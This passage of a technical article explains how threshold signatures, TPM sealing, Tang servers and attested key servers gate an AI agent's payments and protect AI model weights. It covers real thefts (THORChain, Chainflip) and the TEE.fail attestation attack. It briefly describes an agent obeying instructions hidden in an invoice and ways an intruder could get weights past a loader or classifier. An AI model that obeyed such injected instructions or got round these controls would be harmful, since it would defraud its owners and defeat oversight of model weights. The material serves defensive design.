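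The parties can get the inverse of k with the same trick. Suppose they are working modulo 17 and k is 5. They create a random number that neither of them knows, say 4, jointly multiply it by k, and publish the result, 20, which is 3 modulo 17. This reveals nothing about k, because for every possible k, some random number would give the same result. The inverse of 3 is 6, so each party multiplies its part of the random 4 by 6. The parts now add up to 24, which is 7 modulo 17. This is the inverse of 5, because 5 · 7 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17.

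The extra steps don't make ECDSA slow. Laud and colleagues report about 18 milliseconds of computation per signature for their two-party version, compared with 30 for their RSA scheme. But the extra steps give programmers more chances to make a mistake that exposes a secret.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

A company can avoid joint calculation by using a multisignature. The agent and the validator each have their own complete key, and the bank pays only if both have signed the order.

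The bank can then see that the validator signed, and it can apply different rules to different payments, such as accepting the agent's signature alone for amounts under 100 euros. With a threshold signature, the bank sees only one signature under one key, so it can't tell whether two parties took part or someone has assembled the key and is signing alone.

A threshold signature doesn't show who signed, which matters when investigating a fraud. If three of five directors have to approve a payment, three separate signatures show which directors did. A 3-of-5 threshold signature looks the same for all ten possible groups of three. The coordinator can record who sent each partial signature, but an investigator then has to trust those records.

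Threshold signatures are smaller than multisignatures. One Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and three take 192, a difference that matters on a blockchain where users pay for space but hardly matters to a bank. Multisignatures are easier for signers to manage because each person can sign at any time, whereas FROST needs two rounds of messages and all the chosen signers have to return for the second.

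With a multisignature, the company has to ask the bank to replace a public key when the validator changes. Threshold signers can replace the shares among themselves and keep the same public key, so the bank doesn't have to do anything. But the bank also wouldn't notice if the company switched to a split that lets the agent sign alone. The old shares can still be used together to sign until enough of their holders destroy them.

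For a company that can decide what its bank checks, two separate signatures are the safer default, because they need no joint protocol and the effector can check for itself that both are present. Threshold signing is the way to gate a system that accepts only one signature and can't be changed. Boneh and colleagues pointed to old web browsers such as Netscape 3.0, which could check a signature but could not find out whether the signer's certificate had been revoked.

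### Standards and post-quantum signatures

In January 2026, NIST opened a public call for threshold schemes, asking teams for a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). A threshold version of a NIST signature must produce output that the standard verification procedure accepts. NIST is collecting reference material for public study, not choosing a single winner. It expects to report on the submissions around 2027, and that report may lead to recommendations.

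Teams first have to present their plans in previews. NIST (2026) lists 60 of them: 26 in the first round, 10 in the second, and 24 in a third round with talks from 30 September to 13 October 2026. The schemes previewed include FROST, SplitKey and several versions of threshold ECDSA. The call originally set 19 October as the deadline for complete packages, but NIST now won't confirm a deadline until after the third round.

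A large enough quantum computer could break all the signatures described so far by factoring RSA moduli or solving the discrete logarithm problem. NIST plans to stop allowing its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, except in combination with a resistant scheme, and has already standardised ML-DSA as one of the replacements. The previews include threshold versions of ML-DSA from at least four teams: Mithril, Quorus, TALUS, and the makers of SplitKey, whose protocol is called Trilithium.

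ML-DSA resembles a Schnorr signature. The signer picks a random y, commits to it, hashes the commitment with the message to get c, and answers with z = y + c·s. But the commitment contains only the leading digits of a value computed from y, and adding rounded shares can give a different result from rounding their sum. If two parties hold 0.4 each, both shares round to 0, while their sum, 0.8, rounds to 1. The signer also has to discard z and start again whenever it is too large, because its size would reveal something about the key. Two parties therefore have to check z against the limit without either of them seeing it.

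Trilithium does this with general techniques for calculating on split data. Laud and colleagues report that each signing attempt takes 14 round trips between the phone and the server and needs up to 100 megabytes of random data from a third party. With several attempts running in parallel, a signature takes 1.5 to 3.5 seconds on a fast network and 4.8 to 7.5 seconds with a 100-millisecond delay between phone and server. That wait would be noticeable when logging in to a website, but not to a supplier expecting a 5,000-euro payment. A multisignature avoids the joint calculation because the agent and the validator can each make an ordinary ML-DSA signature of about 2.4 kilobytes, and the bank can check both.

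### An attack that depends on an open problem

Security proofs for threshold signatures often show only static security, which assumes that the attacker chooses which signers to take over before the protocol starts. Real intruders can watch the protocol before choosing, and a scheme that withstands them has adaptive security. Brandão and Peralta strongly prefer schemes with a proof of adaptive security but don't require one because such proofs are difficult.

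At Crypto 2025, Crites and Stewart described how an adaptive attacker might forge signatures in FROST and many similar schemes while controlling one signer fewer than the threshold. The attacker builds the R of a forged signature by combining the signers' public key shares at random. The missing z is a weighted sum of the signers' secret shares. Calculating that sum usually takes a full threshold of shares, but some particular set of signers one short of the threshold might hold enough to do it. If the attacker could find that set, they could take over its members and complete the forgery without anyone signing anything.

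Crites and Stewart call the attack "plausible" because nobody knows whether the set can be found efficiently. They have not forged a FROST signature. The attack fails if the search is hard, but if it is easy, these schemes are secure only against static attackers, not adaptive ones. Their result shows that any proof of full adaptive security for these schemes must assume, in some form, that the search is hard.

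Crites and four other researchers also presented proofs that FROST withstands adaptive attackers. Under the assumptions already used to prove its static security, it withstands an adaptive attacker who takes over up to half as many signers as the static proof allows. The proof for the full number relies on an idealised model of what attackers can do and a new assumption about a closely related search problem.

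The possible attack matters mostly for large groups of signers. With Ed25519, the chance that a given set of signers fits a random forgery is about one in 2^252. A 2-of-3 arrangement has only three sets to try, each a single signer, so an attacker who tried billions of forgeries would almost certainly not find a match. A single forgery has a good chance of fitting some set only when the group is around 256 signers, since there are about 2^252 ways to choose 128 of them.

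## When the joint signing protocol gives the key away

The usual reason to split a signing key is to remove a single point of failure, since a thief who breaks into one machine gets only a useless share. Shamir's scheme guarantees this for a secret in storage. But in threshold signing, the holders also send each other numbers calculated from their shares for every payment. The reasoning therefore depends on the unstated assumption that these messages reveal nothing useful, even to a participant who breaks the rules. In May 2026, a thief proved this assumption wrong for the software of the THORChain network.

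### The THORChain theft

THORChain lets people swap coins between blockchains, for example bitcoin for ether. It keeps the coins in vaults, each with its own key, and splits each key among nodes, which are computers run by independent operators. About two-thirds of a vault's nodes, such as 12 out of 18, have to sign each payment. Anyone who puts up a large enough deposit can run a node. The nodes signed with GG20, a threshold ECDSA protocol that uses Paillier encryption to multiply secrets.

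THORChain says in the first of its three reports on the theft that the presumed attacker joined the developers' chat on 1 May and asked how to get a node admitted. On 13 May, a new node with a deposit of about 635,000 RUNE, the network's own coin, joined one of the five vaults. When nodes create a vault key, each also publishes a Paillier public key, which should be the product of two large primes. The new node published a number with more than two prime factors, and the other nodes accepted it.

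The node then made signing rounds fail 864 times over two and a half days, according to THORChain's second report. Each failure leaked a little of the other nodes' shares. The network charges nodes a small penalty for failing, which the attacker paid. By 15 May, the attacker could calculate the vault's whole key, and moved the coins out without any other node's help. THORChain put the loss at $10.7 million in its first report and about $10 million in its second.

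### Why three minor flaws were enough

In Paillier multiplication, the replying node hides its secret behind a random number called the mask. Three protections are meant to stop a dishonest node from learning the other's secret, but each had a flaw.

The first protection is the check on Paillier keys. The nodes checked that the large number in each key had the right length, no very small prime factors and no repeated ones, but they didn't establish that it had exactly two prime factors. Nobody knows a quick way to count the prime factors of a number that large. Without that check, the key's maker can choose the factors so that answers encrypted under the key reveal partial information.

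The mask should still have hidden that information. But the node that adds the mask also sends a proof that it followed the rules. This proof uses another random number to hide the mask, and the library drew that number from too small a range to hide it. Similarly, adding a random amount between 1 and 10 euros to a salary doesn't hide the salary, because the total is still close to it.

Finally, each node has to prove that the number it submits is within the size limit. The attack needed a number far above that limit. The library didn't tie the proof to the submitted number, so the attacker could submit a number that the proof didn't cover.

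THORChain's security team concludes in the third report that fixing any one of these flaws would have stopped this attack. With only the malformed key, an attacker would have had about a one in 131,000 chance of learning anything useful from each signing session, and less than a 1% chance of getting even one useful fragment from 864 sessions.

### Why THORChain hadn't installed the fixes

THORChain's signing code came from a library published by Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. Binance had fixed two of the flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain still used an older version. Its team had reviewed the flaws and concluded that none alone justified an emergency upgrade.

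The malformed key is the same kind of weakness as BitForge and TSSHOCK, two sets of attacks that researchers disclosed in 2023. In late 2025, THORChain rechecked both and concluded that neither applied to its version. Even if that was correct, checking for known attacks couldn't rule out a new combination of known flaws.

THORChain also had practical reasons to wait. Changing cryptographic code can introduce new mistakes, and the project already planned to replace GG20, though a planned replacement is a poor reason to leave known flaws in software that still protects money. In November 2025 it had hired Silence Labs to adapt DKLS, a threshold ECDSA scheme that doesn't need Paillier encryption. Silence Labs was due to deliver in the first half of 2026, and the theft happened during that period.

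THORChain calls the attack a zero-day, one that defenders didn't know about beforehand, because no published analysis had connected the three flaws. THORChain has an obvious interest in saying so, and the fixes had been public for more than a year. Still, the attack seems to have been difficult. Two cryptographers who already knew where to look and used advanced AI models had to work around the clock to reproduce it. In Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*, Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, warns that AI may be making such flaws easier to find.

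### A safety check that the thief bypassed

Before signing a payment, each THORChain node simulated it and refused to sign if the payment would leave the vault with less money than it owed. This check didn't stop the thief, who had the whole key and could sign payments without sending the nodes a request. The blockchains holding the coins accepted any valid signature under that key.

This fails the test with the unplugged validator. The thief could have disconnected every honest node and still taken the money.

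A second version of the check compared the vaults' actual balances with their expected balances. If more than 66% of nodes reported a shortfall of over 1% on a blockchain, THORChain stopped trading on it. This version detected the theft within minutes and halted signing and trading on six blockchains within about 52 minutes, but the coins were already gone. The other four vaults were safe because they had different keys. To attack one of them, the thief would have needed another node in that vault, with a deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

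### Raising the threshold without anyone noticing

A dishonest participant can also make a key unusable, without learning anything about it, when the holders create the key without a dealer. Each holder deals out shares of their own line, and everyone adds up the shares they receive. Suppose the agent uses 4 + 2x, the validator 5 + x and the backup 2 + 2x. The sum is 11 + 5x, the line from the earlier 2-of-3 example, but this time nobody has seen the 11.

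If the agent uses 4 + 2x + x² instead, the sum is a parabola, and the shares modulo 17 are 0, 8 and 1. When the agent and the validator combine their shares as before, they get 2·0 − 8 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17, but the key is 11. Any signature they make this way is therefore invalid. All three holders together could still recover the key, but if the agent had also added an x³ term, three shares would not be enough.

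Feldman's check doesn't catch this, because every share matches the numbers the agent published. But the agent published three numbers where a line needs two, so the other holders only have to count them. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* lists ten implementations that didn't check the count, including the reference implementation of FROST. The security firm notified their maintainers in January 2024. With a new key, a test signature would reveal the problem before anyone deposits money. The danger is greater when holders redistribute shares of an existing key, because they could permanently lose access to the money it controls. Trail of Bits found no redistribution software with this flaw.

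The firm had started looking after reviewing the code of Chainflip, another network for swapping coins, which did count the numbers.

### How Chainflip lost its shares

Chainflip's careful signing code didn't prevent a theft about three years after that review. The network signed with FROST and required 100 of up to 150 nodes to take part. On 21 November 2026, a thief took about $12.6 million from its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says the vault signatures were valid, but the thief had made them outside the network. Chainflip's *egress broadcasting funds* explains that a request on the network's own blockchain normally starts each signing.

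Each withdrawal carries a number that can be used only once, and Chainflip normally increases it by one each time. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) cites the data firm Bitquery, which found that the signature used in the Ethereum theft was the only one of 299,677 since 2023 to break the sequence. Requiring the next number wouldn't have stopped a thief with a working key, who could have looked it up.

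Chainflip published its first explanation on 23 November. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* recounts that the attacker had registered a node with the minimum deposit of 20,500 FLIP, worth roughly 10,000 dollars before the theft. The node never joined the signing group, but registration allowed it to connect to nodes in the group. Chainflip believes that a bug in another developer's networking library then let the attacker run code on those machines and copy their key shares.

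Some of these steps remained unconfirmed in the first report, according to Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor*, and Chainflip promised another. If its explanation is right, the thief didn't have to break FROST. Needing 100 shares gave little protection if the same bug could expose all of them. (A valid signature doesn't always mean a stolen key: Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* describes a theft that 11 of 15 keys signed, though Liquid denies that any key leaked.)

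The thief took most of the bitcoin about half an hour before emptying the Ethereum vault. An automatic shutdown might have saved the $4.86 million on Ethereum, but the warning after the first withdrawal didn't trigger one. Later that morning, about 10.5 more bitcoin left an older vault address. The network had switched to a new key by then, but that couldn't protect coins still under an old one. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) interpreted this later withdrawal as a rescue by Chainflip, but Chainflip's later total counts it as stolen.

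### Mathematics, protocol and code

None of these failures required breaking the underlying mathematics. The THORChain attacker didn't factor an honest node's Paillier key, and the Chainflip thief apparently didn't solve a discrete logarithm.

A protocol adds a sequence of messages and checks to the mathematics. A security proof covers that sequence under stated assumptions, including what dishonest participants can do. THORChain's reports differ somewhat on whether GG20 was at fault. The second describes a weakness in the protocol, while the third places the flaws in the code.

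Code can omit a check that the proof relies on. If the protocol's description leaves that check implicit, it is harder to say whether the protocol or the code is at fault. This may be why so many programmers wrote code that accepts a curve of the wrong degree. Chainflip's problem seems to have been in code unrelated to signatures. A proof about FROST doesn't rule out an intruder reaching the share through a networking library on the same machine.

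### Defences and their limits

Simpler signature schemes remove some opportunities for mistakes. THORChain's vault keys for Solana, which used a different kind of signature without Paillier encryption, were not vulnerable to the attack. This is a good reason to prefer FROST or DKLS to GG20 for a new system. But FROST implementations had the threshold-raising flaw, and Chainflip used FROST.

A network that keeps Paillier encryption can require every node to prove that its key is well formed. By August 2026, THORChain had added two such proofs and fixed the other two flaws. In one proof, a node answers 80 challenges that test whether the number in its key has the required two-prime structure. A cheating node would need about 2^80 attempts to pass, or 38,000 years at a trillion attempts per second. The other proof shows that the node knows two factors of suitable size, which isn't enough alone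 because the factors may not be prime, as in 1,155 = 33 × 35. THORChain acknowledges that these proofs can't rule out every other bug.

Monitoring for unusual failures would probably have caught the THORChain attacker, because one node caused far more than its share of them. The network penalised each failure but didn't track the pattern, which it now plans to do. In a large network, honest nodes often go offline, so the alarm has to tolerate some failures. A validator that signs with only one agent can set a stricter limit and stop after a few failed rounds until someone has investigated. But at Chainflip, the attacker's node never took part in signing, so there were no failed rounds to count.

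THORChain is also considering requiring two signatures for each vault, from systems that use different cryptography, so a flaw in one system wouldn't be enough to steal the coins. The blockchain holding the coins has to check both signatures, and the two sets of key shares need to be on different machines. If each node stored a share of both keys, an intruder like Chainflip's could copy both.

Leaks through joint signing are another reason to prefer two separate signatures for the invoice gate. With separate signatures, the agent never takes part in a calculation that uses the validator's secret key. The validator's signing code must still be sound and its machine secure.

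## Hardware and servers that release a key only under set conditions

A gate can also keep a key whole but locked. A chip or server unlocks the key only after checking a condition, such as which software a machine has started or whether another party has signed a permission. Companies have long used this method to protect disks, and AI laboratories now want to use it to protect their models.

### Sealing a secret to a machine's software

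A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in most modern PCs and servers. It has registers that software can only extend. To extend a register, the chip hashes the register's old value together with a new measurement, usually the hash of a program, and stores the result. Software therefore can't simply set one of these registers to a chosen value.

When the machine starts, its first piece of firmware hashes the next program, extends a register in the chip with that hash, and only then runs the program. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. An altered program can't conceal the change, because the chip has its hash before it runs.

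A toy hash might multiply the register's old value by 3, add the new measurement and reduce the result modulo 17. Suppose the register starts at 0 and the firmware, boot loader and operating system have measurements 5, 4 and 9. The register's value becomes 5, then 2 (19 modulo 17), then 15. If somebody alters the boot loader so that its measurement is 6, the values are 5, 4 and 4. The altered loader could restore the final value of 15 by reporting 3 instead of 9 for the operating system, since 3·4 + 3 = 15. With a real hash, nobody can feasibly find a measurement that does this.

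To seal a secret, the TPM encrypts it so that only this chip can decrypt it, and attaches the register values required to release it. To unseal the secret, the machine sends the encrypted package back to the chip, which returns the secret only if the current register values match the required ones.

Legitimate updates also change the measurements and would lock the owner out. wolfSSL's *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* describes how a signing key can approve new register values without resealing the secret. Whoever can use that key decides which software counts as legitimate. wolfSSL keeps the key in the machine's own TPM, so an intruder who could get the TPM to sign with it could approve altered software.

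Sealing alone involves no second party, so it isn't a gate. According to the documentation for OKD, a system for running software on groups of servers, a thief who takes a whole machine can switch it on, let it decrypt its own disks as usual, and intercept the data.

### Adding an outside signature

TPM 2.0, the current version, can also require a signature from an outside key before it unseals data. The developers' notes *TPM2_PolicySigned*, named after the command that does this, suggest several signers, including a smartcard that its owner has unlocked with a PIN and a server that has checked the machine's state. A policy can require both matching register values and a signature.

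Suppose the agent's machine holds a sealed key and the policy names the company's validator as the signer. The agent opens a session with its TPM, which returns a fresh random number, and sends that number to the validator with its request. If the validator approves, it signs a hash of four fields:

- the random number, which ties the approval to this session
- an expiry time in seconds
- a hash of the exact TPM command, including its parameters
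- a label that the policy can require, for example to state a purpose

The TPM computes the same hash itself and checks the signature. The sealed package also fixes which public key is the validator's, so the agent can't appoint a new validator by swapping the key in a record.

All four fields are optional, and what the gate enforces depends on which ones the validator fills in. The example in Arch Linux's manual page *tpm2_policysigned* leaves the random number, command hash and label empty and sets the expiry to zero, so the signer signs only four zero bytes. According to ManKier's *tpm2_policysigned*, a zero expiry means no time limit. An agent that received this signature once could save it and keep unsealing the secret with the validator disconnected. The example is fine for learning the commands, but a real system that copied it would need the validator's approval only once.

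A negative expiry has a similar effect for a limited time, because it makes the TPM issue a ticket that the agent can present in later sessions instead of a new signature until the ticket expires.

### Asking a key server

A separate key server can also hold the key until the machine requesting it proves what software it is running. The proof is an attestation, a statement of the software's measurements that the machine's hardware signs with its own key. RFC 9334, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls the requesting machine the attester. A verifier compares the attestation with reference values, such as the hashes of approved programs, and a relying party, here the key server, acts on the result. The key server can do the verification itself or leave it to a specialised service, in which case it acts on any mistakes that service makes.

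Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for this. Pattern Labs is a security company and Anthropic is the AI laboratory that makes the Claude models. The attester is an enclave, a program in a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The release goes like this:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and gets an attestation that includes the public one.
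2. It sends the attestation to the key server over an encrypted connection.
3. The server checks the hardware's signature and the measurements.
4. The server encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.

The temporary key is necessary because untrusted programs outside the enclave relay its messages. If there were no temporary key and the encrypted connection had a flaw, one of those programs could forward a genuine attestation and keep the key sent in return.

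The server's list of approved programs must be kept up to date. If a company retires an enclave program because of a security flaw but leaves its hash on the list, an attacker can start the old program, let it pass attestation, and use the flaw to take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

A hash alone also doesn't show what the program does, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the approved program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that every party build the program independently and compare the results, which works only if the build process gives identical output each time.

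### A server that never learns the key

Tang is a network server that helps machines unlock their disks at start-up without anyone typing a password. Clevis is the program that contacts it. Tweedale (2016) explains in *Introduction to Tang and Clevis* that in an earlier system, Deo, the server decrypted each machine's key and sent it back, so the server had access to every key. Tang uses the McCallum-Relyea exchange to prevent this.

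The exchange uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added and subtracted by fixed rules. If G is a point, 7G is the sum of seven copies of G. Finding a large multiplier from G and the result is a form of the discrete logarithm problem. On the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the multiples of the point G = (5, 1) repeat after 19 steps, so 21G equals 2G.

The set-up happens once:

- The server picks a secret s = 7 and publishes S = sG = 7G, which is (0, 6).
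- The client picks c = 3 and calculates C = cG = 3G, which is (10, 6).
- The client calculates K = cS = 21G, which is 2G, or (6, 3). It uses K to lock the disk.
- The client stores S and C, and forgets c and K.

To recover K after a restart, the client needs the server:

- The client picks a new random number e = 5 and sends X = C + eG = 8G, which is (13, 7).
- The server multiplies by its secret and returns sX = 56G, which is 18G, or (5, 16).
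- The client calculates eS = 35G, which is 16G, or (10, 11).
- The client subtracts this from the reply and gets 18G − 16G = 2G. This is K.

It works because sX is sC + seG. The client can subtract seG without knowing s, because seG equals eS. This leaves sC, which equals cS because both are scG.

The random e, drawn uniformly from 0 to 18, hides C from the server as completely as one of two additive shares hides a key. Heinlein Support's *Network Bound Disk Encryption* (2018) compares the exchange with a simpler one in which the client sends C and the server returns K directly. In that version, the server and anyone listening learn K. In the McCallum-Relyea exchange, an eavesdropper sees X and sX but can't feasibly compute K from them. Red Hat's *NBDE (Network-Bound Disk Encryption) Technology* notes that the connection therefore needs no encryption and that the server stores nothing about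 its clients.

The server's operator could still unlock a stolen disk, because the disk contains C, and 7C is K. So could an attacker who tricks the client into using the attacker's public key during set-up and later steals the disk. In the example in Debian's copy of the Clevis instructions, the program shows a fingerprint of the server's signing key and asks whether to trust it.

Tang passes the unplugged-validator test because the disk stays locked when the Tang server is off. But the server checks almost nothing about a request. The value X in each request is random and doesn't identify the disk, so the server can't block requests for a particular stolen disk. In practice, it answers any machine that can reach it. Tang therefore stops a thief who carries an encrypted machine out of the building, but not an intruder who has attached a stolen disk to the company's own network.

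### Requiring the chip and the server together

Clevis can split a disk's unlocking secret with Shamir's scheme, seal one share in the TPM and lock the other with a Tang server. With a threshold of two, the machine needs both shares to unlock the disk. The table covers the case where the TPM seals its share to the measurements of the normal boot software and the Tang server is reachable only from the company's network.

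| What happens | TPM only | Tang only | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief takes the disk home | Locked | Locked | Locked |
| Thief takes the whole machine home | Unlocks | Locked | Locked |
| Intruder attaches the disk to another machine on the network | Locked | Unlocks | Locked |
| Intruder alters the boot software on the network | Locked | Unlocks | Locked |
| Intruder takes over the running machine | Already unlocked | Already unlocked | Already unlocked |

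If the company adds a second Tang server as a spare, a plain 2-of-3 threshold would let the two servers unlock the disk without the chip. To require the chip and either server, the company has to nest one split inside another.

### Encrypted model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A laboratory can encrypt the weights and use a key server that releases the decryption key only to machines running approved software.

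Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key server. A cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account there can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. A server that the laboratory builds itself avoids that risk but is hard to build securely. The key service can also run inside the same enclave as the model, so that the key never leaves the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND as requiring this third option for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states.

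Of the three options, having the enclave make and keep its own key protects best against theft, but then no separate party has to agree each time the enclave decrypts the weights. A laboratory that wants a veto would have to add one, for example by having the enclave require an outside signature.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline by default and connecting it only when somebody needs to load the weights. An intruder cannot request the key from the server while it is offline.

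Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the company's own version, which it was still developing in June 2025. A small trusted program, the loader, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator chips that run the model. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. Most of the surrounding software can then change often without having access to the weights. Anthropic called the work early and said it was too soon to predict what designs would result.

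Two-person approval was already in use for access to model weights. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic says that an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorisation, and that the permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a similar system for storage that contains weights, with several approvers and permissions that expire.

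These systems make it harder to steal weights through one hijacked account, but the reports don't show that access is impossible without the second person. Anthropic lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so other routes existed. Its security standard at the time also excluded what it called sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, a group that included anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process weights. Anthropic therefore wasn't claiming to stop determined insiders who use the approval system.

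In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its most capable models. It also paused internal work on its Astra model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI was using encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. OpenAI's description of these controls doesn't mention attestation. Encryption without attestation still stops someone who copies the stored files from reading them, but any program or person that can obtain the key can decrypt them.

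Attested hardware for running models is on the market. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI company Cohere describes a Cohere service that runs models in a protected virtual machine and uses Intel's attestation service as the verifier. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a set-up in which a machine receives the model's decryption key only after both its processor and its accelerator pass attestation. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in these publications that it already protects its main models this way.

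### After the key is out

NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. It also means that the key server checks the machine only once, and the machine can then use the key until something clears its memory. If the laboratory later wants to withdraw access, the server can refuse further requests for the key but can't take back the one it has sent. The laboratory has to shut the machine down and, if the key has leaked, encrypt the weights again with a new key. Re-encryption doesn't protect the weights if someone has already copied them in decrypted form.

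Sealing in a TPM has the same weakness. Boot software can extend the register again after unsealing the secret, so that the register no longer matches the required value when later programs start. This prevents a second unsealing but doesn't remove the copy already in memory.

An attestation also describes the software as it was when the machine measured it. If an intruder later exploits a bug in the running program, the measurements may still match the approved version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an intruder could get in, such as through errors in the code that reads model files or user requests.

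Even software without bugs can do something its owner doesn't want. Suppose the company's key server releases the bank signing key to the agent's machine after attestation confirms that the machine is running the approved agent program. If the language model then follows instructions hidden in an invoice, the approved program pays the fraudster. Attestation is more informative for a program that does one simple thing, such as Anthropic's loader, because people can review what it will do with the key.

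### When the hardware's word is false

Attestation works only if nobody else can sign with the hardware's key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could get that key. They named the attack TEE.fail.

The attacker puts a device between the processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs under $1,000. The data is encrypted, but SC Media reports that the attack exploits the deterministic encryption in Intel's and AMD's chips, which always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same text. By watching for repeats, the researchers extracted secret keys, including attestation keys from machines that were fully up to date and rated trustworthy.

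An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for an unprotected machine. The researchers also used extracted keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's accelerators, so that AI workloads could run outside the protected environment. An unprotected machine with a forged attestation would pass a key server's check, and the server would send it the key to the weights.

AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to prevent. Intel doesn't plan one either, according to SC Media. Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks on servers with an older type of memory, had appeared weeks earlier.

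Because the attack requires physical access, a software agent can't attach a device to the memory of the server it runs on without a human accomplice, and neither can a remote hacker. But a data-centre employee can, and so can a government that seizes the building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry definition by which this kind of hardware should make theft too expensive to be worthwhile, but $1,000 is very little compared with the value of a leading model. By their account, RAND's two highest security levels require protection against physical attacks, so a laboratory using AMD's technology would have to get that protection from guards, locks and tamper-resistant cases. Anthropic said in 2025 that it relied on its compute providers for building security.

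A key server can refuse attestations from machines that aren't on a list of the laboratory's own machines. Otherwise an attacker could buy a server of the same model and extract its attestation key without going to the data centre. The list doesn't help once the attacker has reached one of the listed machines.

Some published attacks need no device. The timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on the integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines. It also includes a weakness that Google found in 2025 in how AMD's processors checked signatures on their own internal code, and HyperTheft (2024), an attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data.

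### Keeping the key and approving each use

A company can avoid releasing a signing key at all. The hardware keeps the key, and the validator approves each signature.

The TPM on the agent's machine can enforce separate approval for each invoice payment. The company creates the signing key inside the chip, with a policy that requires the validator's approval, and registers the public key with the bank. For each payment, the validator reads the order, hashes the command "sign this order", and signs an approval containing that hash and the session's random number. The TPM will then sign only that order, whereas an agent that had once unsealed the key could use it to sign anything. This works only if nothing else, such as a password, can authorise the chip to sign with that key.

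Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a good key server never gives out its keys and performs only a few fixed operations with them, such as decryption. But large files usually have two layers of encryption. One key encrypts the file, and the server's key encrypts that key. The server decrypts the file key and sends it to the requesting machine, which then has lasting access to the file even though the server's own key never left the server.

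Model weights are hard to use without releasing them in readable form, because accelerators need them in that form to calculate each answer and methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are still too slow for large models. A payment key, by contrast, can stay in the chip because it only has to produce a signature.

Approval for each use would therefore have to come after decryption. Anthropic has mentioned a possible future safeguard in which the loader could require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that checks for harmful content, before running the model. The loader would be the effector and the classifier the validator. The cryptography would protect the signature, but the decrypted weights would already be in the accelerator's memory, so an intruder who got past the loader could run or copy the model without the classifier's signature.

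## Commands that a device obeys only with a valid authenticator

A valve, a satellite or a chip can check approvals itself, as the bank does in the invoice example. Only the validator holds the command key, which it uses to compute an authenticator, a code or signature specific to one command. The proposer can only request a command, and the device ignores any command without a valid authenticator.

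### What the message has to contain

Suppose a software agent runs a waterworks. To open valve 7 to 40%, it sends a request to the validator, a program on a separate machine that checks the tank levels. If the validator approves, it returns a five-field message, which the agent forwards to the valve's controller.

| Field | Content | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Valve 7 | Use the approval on valve 8 |
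| Parameters | Open to 40% | Open the valve to 100% |
| Counter | 118 | Send the same command again and again |
| Expiry | 14:05 today | Keep the command and send it tomorrow, when the tank is full |
| Authenticator | Computed from the other four fields | Write any command itself |

The agent can change any field that the authenticator doesn't cover, so the device can't rely on that field. *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a report by the space agencies' standards committee, CCSDS, explains the reasoning behind their common standard for protecting commands to spacecraft. One radio link carries several streams of commands. The authenticator always covers the stream's number, because an attacker could otherwise move a command from one stream to another. Covering the spacecraft's number is optional, but CCSDS advises it for satellites that share keys.

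Encrypted commands still need an authenticator. With some common ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. For example, the number 40 is 0101000 in binary, and flipping its third digit gives 56. An attacker who knows where the number is in the message can make this change without the key. CCSDS warns that encryption alone can give a false sense of security.

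Commands still need an expiry time even if they carry a counter. If the agent withholds command 118 and the valve receives nothing else, 118 stays valid indefinitely. The basic mode for spacecraft commands has a counter but no expiry time, so an attacker could record a command, block it, and deliver it later if no newer command had got through. An expiry time prevents this, but the device then needs a clock that the proposer can't set.

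ESA's *Anti-replay protection mechanisms* (2023) lists timestamps and unique message identifiers as alternatives to sequence numbers. If the identifiers are unordered, the device has to store every one it has accepted. Like a TPM, the device can also issue a random number for the validator to include, but this requires a working link back from the device.

### A replay against a counter window

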